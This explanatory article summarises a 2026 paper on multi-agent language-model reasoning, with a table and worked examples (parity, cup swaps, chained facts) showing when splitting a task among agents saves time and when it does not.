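Companies increasingly run many agents on the same job. Whether this saves time depends on how the parts of the job rely on each other, as *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2026) shows for three kinds of task. In the paper, an input of length N is split equally among w agents. Each agent sees only its own part, writes a chain of thought, and can send or receive one token at a time. The elapsed time is the length of the longest chain of written tokens and messages that must come one after another.

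| Task | Total work | Elapsed time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of one fact | w | constant | constant |
| State tracking | N | N/w + log w | w |
| Chain of k facts | w · k | k | k |

The entries show how each quantity grows, leaving out constant factors.

Recall is the easiest case. Each agent searches its own part of the input for the requested fact, and the one that finds it reports to a manager. Adding agents lets the system handle a longer input with almost no extra messages.

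State tracking gets faster with more agents. To find the parity of 11100100, four agents take two bits each and get 0, 1, 1 and 0. Combining these in pairs gives 1 and 1, and combining those gives 0. The same method works for tracking swapped cups, because each agent can compute the combined effect of its own swaps without knowing how the cups were arranged before them. For 1,024 swaps, one agent needs about 1,024 steps, while 32 agents working in parallel need about 32 steps for their own swaps and 5 more to combine the results.

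More agents can store more facts, but in the worst case they don't shorten the sequence of queries and answers needed to follow a chain of facts. Suppose each agent stores one fact, and a manager has to find the friend of b's boss. The manager first queries all the agents for b's boss and gets the answer a. It needs that answer before it can query them for a's friend.

Extra agents don't reduce the total work either. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that a single agent can imitate any such team by taking each role in turn, doing the same amount of work up to a constant factor. They also prove that a team can't save time if the number of messages stays constant as the input grows, because a single agent could then solve the task in a constant number of steps.

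The proofs assume hard attention, which is at least as powerful here as ordinary attention with fixed precision. They also assume that agents never make mistakes. In practice, a misunderstood message can ruin all the work that depends on it, though in experiments with existing language models, accuracy, messages and token use closely followed the predicted trade-offs. The saving also depends on knowing how to divide the task. When debugging a system in which each fix reveals the next problem, a team can test several explanations at once, but it still has to make the fixes in order.
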